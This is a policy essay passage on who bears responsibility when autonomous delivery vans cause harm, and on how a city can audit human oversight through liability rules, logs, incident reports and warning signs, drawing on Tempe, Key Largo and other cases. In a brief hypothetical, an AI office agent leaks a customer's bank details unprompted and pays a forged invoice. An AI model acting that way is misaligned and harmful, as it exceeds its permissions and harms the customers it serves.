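The two-crash injury trigger will sometimes be wrong. The 20 vans drive 730,000 miles a year, so a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would set it off by chance in about one year in eleven, and a fleet with the human rate would fail to set it off in about one year in four. A one-crash trigger would be set off by more safe fleets that had bad luck, and a three-crash trigger would miss too many dangerous fleets. Because two crashes are weak evidence, they should lead to a speed cap and a review, not a ban.

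The duty manager must be able to stop the vans without asking anyone, because the city's officials may be asleep. But only the city should decide when the vans may return after any of these triggers, because the company loses money every hour that they stand still.

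## Assigning responsibility and checking that the control works

If one of the city's delivery vans injures someone, lawyers and reporters will ask who should have stopped it. Under a control requirement, they may blame the person assigned to intervene, even if that person had no real chance to prevent the injury. The city therefore has to decide who is responsible for harm caused by a van, and keep checking that the people it relies on can still do their jobs.

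### Why the nearest person gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the idea of the moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for a whole system's failure. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began but had kept the reactor running. Even so, a Los Angeles Times headline two weeks later blamed the accident "primarily on human error".

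In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. At very steep angles, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. The French investigators also criticised the plane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

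Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does that and the plane still crashes, the standard treats the autopilot as having worked, which leaves only the pilot to blame. A prosecutor could similarly misuse the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 by arguing that a driver who had that long to take over has no excuse, even though some drivers in takeover studies needed longer.

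Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A city that wants a fair result should investigate before it names anyone as responsible.

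Elish writes about public blame in the United States rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs. Operators can still be partly to blame, since those at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse. But Elish's argument gives investigators a reason to also examine whoever chose the gauges and postponed the repairs.

### Nine jobs for one person

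A person is more likely to take undeserved blame when nobody has specified what they are there to do. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a human might be added to a system to fill, and each role needs different support.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and adjust for unusual cases | Information, time and the power to change the result |
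| Resilience | Act as a backstop when the system fails | An early alarm and a working stop control |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An account of how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected | Time to listen to them |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Real influence over the result |
| Stand-in | Serve as a sign that someone is dealing with a concern | Only to be there |
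| Friction | Slow the process down | A pause that nobody can skip |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that automation would remove | A salary |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Training in explaining it |

A law that requires only "a human in the loop" doesn't specify that person's role, so an employer can choose the cheapest one. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* raises a related problem with European law, which gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions but offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. An official who signs without reading the file is a stand-in, even if lawmakers wanted someone to correct mistakes.

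The roles can also conflict. A remote assistant who has to correct the vans' plans should report every near miss, so that the company can fix the cause. If the assistant also takes the blame for bad outcomes, they have a reason to hide near misses and to refuse any plan that looks unusual. At a benefits agency, a caseworker who gives each claimant an hour-long hearing can't also check 200 fraud flags a day.

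Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of carelessly adding a person to it. For the vans, that means dividing the roles so that the assistant corrects plans, the duty manager can halt the fleet, and the company is responsible for the result.

### The operator in Tempe

Days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator behind the wheel. In March 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

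The operator was partly at fault, because she was streaming a television show on her phone while responsible for a moving car. But Uber had decided to put only one operator in the car, delay the emergency braking and rarely check the recordings of its staff, and no criminal court examined those decisions.

Convicting an operator may deter others from using their phones, but the car's alert will still come just as late. Designers of shared control can therefore leave a serious weakness in a system while someone else takes the criminal blame. A regulator that wants earlier alerts or a second operator has to require them in the permit, because it can't count on prosecutions to lead to these changes.

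### The Autopilot verdict in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian but sounded no alarm and did not brake. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disagreed about whether that had switched off the automatic braking.

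According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the plaintiffs argued that the design was defective in two ways. First, Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on a two-lane county road. Second, the checks on attention were weak. A driver who ignored the warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded them but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

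Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant.

The trial judge upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the cap were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages,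 the total would fall to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

Tesla argues that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Stempel, 2026). NetChoice, a trade association, objects that the award judges a 2019 car by later industry standards. That would be unfair if nobody had thought of the missing safeguards by 2019, but after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB had already urged six carmakers, including Tesla, to limit such systems to suitable conditions and to monitor drivers better. Tesla says NHTSA rejected these recommendations, but NHTSA's letter dates from June 2020, more than a year after the Key Largo crash.

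Tesla has a better argument on causation. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought the stricter lockout Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot that day, but nobody can prove it.

One verdict under appeal doesn't settle the law, but it shows designers that a warning in a manual may not protect a company whose software could have enforced it. It also shows that a company that has recorded 23 lapses by the same driver will struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen the next one.

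The legal pressure on designers depends heavily on who gets hurt. Marquette Law School notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, and that in most states a driver with McGee's share of the fault would recover nothing. Tesla could therefore owe $243 million for a design flaw that kills a bystander but nothing if the same flaw kills the driver. Many cases also never reach a verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) reported another settlement reached just before a jury could decide. A settlement can compensate a family, but it produces no public finding about the design.

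### Three ways to assign liability

The traditional rule makes the operator liable. American aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, whatever the autopilot is doing. The rule is simple to apply and gives operators a reason to pay attention. But a remote assistant on an ordinary wage can't compensate someone for a lost leg or repair the software that caused the injury.

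Alternatively, the law can make the company liable while its system is in charge. Britain, which also protects the user-in-charge from prosecution, has a version of this rule for compensation. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victims of a crash that the vehicle causes while driving itself, and the victims don't have to find the fault in the software first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

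This rule works poorly when the system hands over control just before a crash. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo crash, and the Uber car gave up control 0.02 seconds before impact. If liability depended on who was in charge at the moment of impact, a company could escape it by programming its software to disengage just before a crash. NHTSA's crash-reporting order avoids this problem by covering any crash in which the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. A liability rule could likewise treat the system as in charge until the person has had a fair chance to take over.

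Liability can also depend on each party's actual ability to intervene. A court would then compare the information, time and authority each party had. This is the fairest of the three rules but also the slowest, and it relies on records that the company usually holds. It could also reward a company for making itself unable to intervene, for example by leaving out a stop button. The court should therefore also consider the power the company ought to have had. Otherwise there may be what *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* calls a responsibility gap, in which nobody is held responsible for the harm.

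| Case | Operator liable | Company liable while its system is in charge | Liability follows ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The operator | Uber | Both: Uber for the late alert and weak supervision, the operator for looking at her phone |
| Key Largo | McGee | McGee, because a Level 2 driver stays in charge | Both, much as the jury decided |
| A van hits a child who runs into the road | The remote supervisor | The van company | The van company, if anyone could have prevented it |

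The city should combine the last two rules. The van company's insurer would pay the victim first. The company, its software supplier and anyone else involved would then divide the cost according to what each could have prevented. An employee would be personally liable only for serious misconduct, such as watching a show on duty, and not for missing something that was visible for two seconds. *Humans Outside the Loop* similarly proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, and warns that contracts limiting liability can distance AI companies from the harm their products cause. The licence should therefore bar the van company from passing its fines on to its assistants.

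A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would apply a form of company liability to AI models by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the van company's office agent sent a customer's bank details to a stranger without being told to, the customer could presumably claim from the model's developer under such a rule, even though the van company had chosen the agent's permissions.

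This makes sense because the developer can change the model and the customer can't know whose mistake caused the leak. But if the developer always pays, the van company has less reason to set tight limits. The developer should be able to recover part of the money from a business that removed a safeguard. The bill should also clearly define "unintended". An agent that pays a forged invoice is doing the kind of task its developer intended, although nobody wanted that payment.

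Opponents of heavy liability say it discourages useful inventions. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026. The argument has some force against very large punitive awards, which companies can't predict, but less against a duty to compensate victims, because a safer fleet has fewer victims. At the crash rates in Waymo's own analysis, its cars would lead to far fewer injury claims per mile than human drivers do.

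### What the company has to record

Companies could respond to the Florida verdict by recording less, since Tesla's own data helped the plaintiffs. Even in that case, the plaintiffs had trouble getting data from Tesla, which told them it did not have certain data from the crash that an outside researcher was later able to retrieve. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla has denied accusations by other victims' families that it is slow to hand over data (Michigan Public, 2025).

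The law therefore has to require the records and discourage companies from withholding them. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

Some laws already specify what to record. Under UN Regulation 157, a car must store the time of each transition demand, each override by the driver and each safe stop. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each match, which lets an inspector check whether two people did so.

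The city's vans need four main kinds of record.

| Event | What to record | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request for help | Time, place, reason, camera footage and proposed plan | How often the vans need people, and why |
| Response | Who answered, when they opened the footage, when they decided and what they decided | Whether staff looked before they approved |
| Override or stop order | When the danger first became visible, when the person acted and when the van obeyed | Whether the intervention came in time |
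| Safe stop | Cause, location, duration and anything the van blocked | Whether the fallback is safe |

Each record should include the software version and the number of staff on duty. For overrides, the most important detail is when the danger became visible. In the Tempe crash, a log that recorded only "operator braked" would have made the intervention look successful, but the operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

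The vans should send a copy of each record to a store that the company can't alter. Footage of ordinary streets and people who did nothing unusual raises privacy concerns, so the company could delete it after 30 days unless someone reports an incident. The company should keep the times and decisions for as long as an injured person can sue.

### Which incidents to report

The city should require a report after any crash, and also when a van enters a closed street, fails to obey a stop order, stops somewhere dangerous or loses its connection without reaching a safe fallback. It should also require a report when an override comes too late, even if nobody is hurt. Requiring reports only for crashes would have missed the Waymo cars that drove into a closed section of freeway without hitting anything.

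The duty to report crashes should apply regardless of fault. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident records for its self-driving cars that attributed nearly all the collisions to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. If the company could leave out every crash that was legally someone else's fault, the city would not see such a pattern.

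Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. The city should ask for a call within an hour after any injury, because it may have to stop the other 19 vans. Near misses can go into a monthly report, with the number of miles and requests, so the city can calculate rates. Staff should be able to report near misses without punishment, as in the proposed military incident repository.

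### Who checks the records

The company will usually find a fault first, but it has a reason to interpret its own records in its favor. An auditor that the company hires has a reason to stay on good terms with its client. City inspectors are more independent but may not understand the software. A small city does best to choose an outside auditor itself, decide what the auditor examines and have the company pay for the audit.

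The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see much more than visitors would, but might start to share the company's view of its risks. Rotating them every year or two would reduce that danger.

The auditor should compare the company's records with evidence the company doesn't control, such as police reports, ambulance calls and complaints from residents. The auditor should also check a random sample of requests against the original footage. If one record in a hundred were wrong, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record. The vans make about 320 requests a day, so this is less than a day's worth, but the sample should be drawn from the whole year. The auditor should also run the surprise drills, so that the company can't warn its staff.

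### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve almost every request within seconds | Too many routine requests, or growing trust in the machine | Plant errors, and stop asking for approval of harmless actions |
| Overrides come after the harm or just before it | The alert is late, or people have too little time | Alert earlier or lower the speed; if neither works, stop counting the override as a safeguard |
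| Supervisors ask a manager before stopping a van | They lack authority, or fear blame for the delay | Give them written authority, and never punish a stop made in good faith |
| One person repeatedly triggers attention warnings | The lockout is too easy to reset | Suspend that person's use of the system for days, not minutes |
| The system hands over moments before a crash | It detects danger too late | Treat it as still in charge, and restrict where it operates |
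| Staff refuse many good plans | They distrust the machine or fear blame | Show them the results of past decisions |
| Nobody reports near misses | Staff expect punishment, or don't know what counts | Protect people who report, and check a sample of the footage |
| Records are missing around an incident | The recorder failed, or someone deleted them | Suspend the van, and use the outside copy |

None of these signs proves that the control has failed. If one plan in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect assistant approves 99% of plans, and an assistant who never looks approves 100%. At 16 requests per hour of work, they differ by about one refusal every six hours. Response times and planted errors distinguish the two assistants much sooner.

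LexBlog's *AI Security A Human in the Loop Is Essential Its Not Enough* (2026) explains why approval tends to become automatic. The reviewer is slower than the machine and holds up the work, so the organisation reduces the review, sometimes without a formal decision. An auditor should therefore compare what staff do now with the procedure the regulator approved.

*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes that when software makes thousands of decisions about people, human experts review only those that someone appeals. This would free experts from routine approvals and give them more time for disputed cases. But it protects only people who know about a decision and can contest it. Many of the people whom Michigan's MIDAS program accused of fraud never read its questionnaires. An agency that adopts this approach should also review a random sample of decisions that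 nobody appealed.

### Do logs reward paperwork?

The strongest evidence for this objection comes from Key Largo, where Tesla recorded every strikeout but the records protected no one. A company can keep perfect logs of a system that is still dangerous. Its staff may also try to meet the targets instead of making the system safer. An assistant can meet a five-minute limit by approving every plan immediately, and a company can program its vans to take more risks so that they request help less often.

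A record is useful for safety when it leads to action. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, or about one every four days. If they had come at an even pace and the third had suspended Autopilot for the rest of the three months, he would have lost the feature in less than two weeks. He might still have crashed while reaching for his phone, but he would not have been expecting Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

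The city can make the numbers harder to manipulate by judging each one alongside another that gets worse when someone cheats. Faster answers should count as an improvement only if staff still catch the planted errors, and fewer requests should count only if the vans' unassisted plans remain safe. The city should stop collecting any type of record that inspectors haven't used for two years.

The vans and the assistants' screens can record times and footage automatically, so most of this needs no paperwork. The centre should ask for written reasons only after a small random sample of approvals and refusals. An assistant who has to explain every approval will soon paste in the same sentence each time, and one who has to explain only refusals will find it easier to approve.
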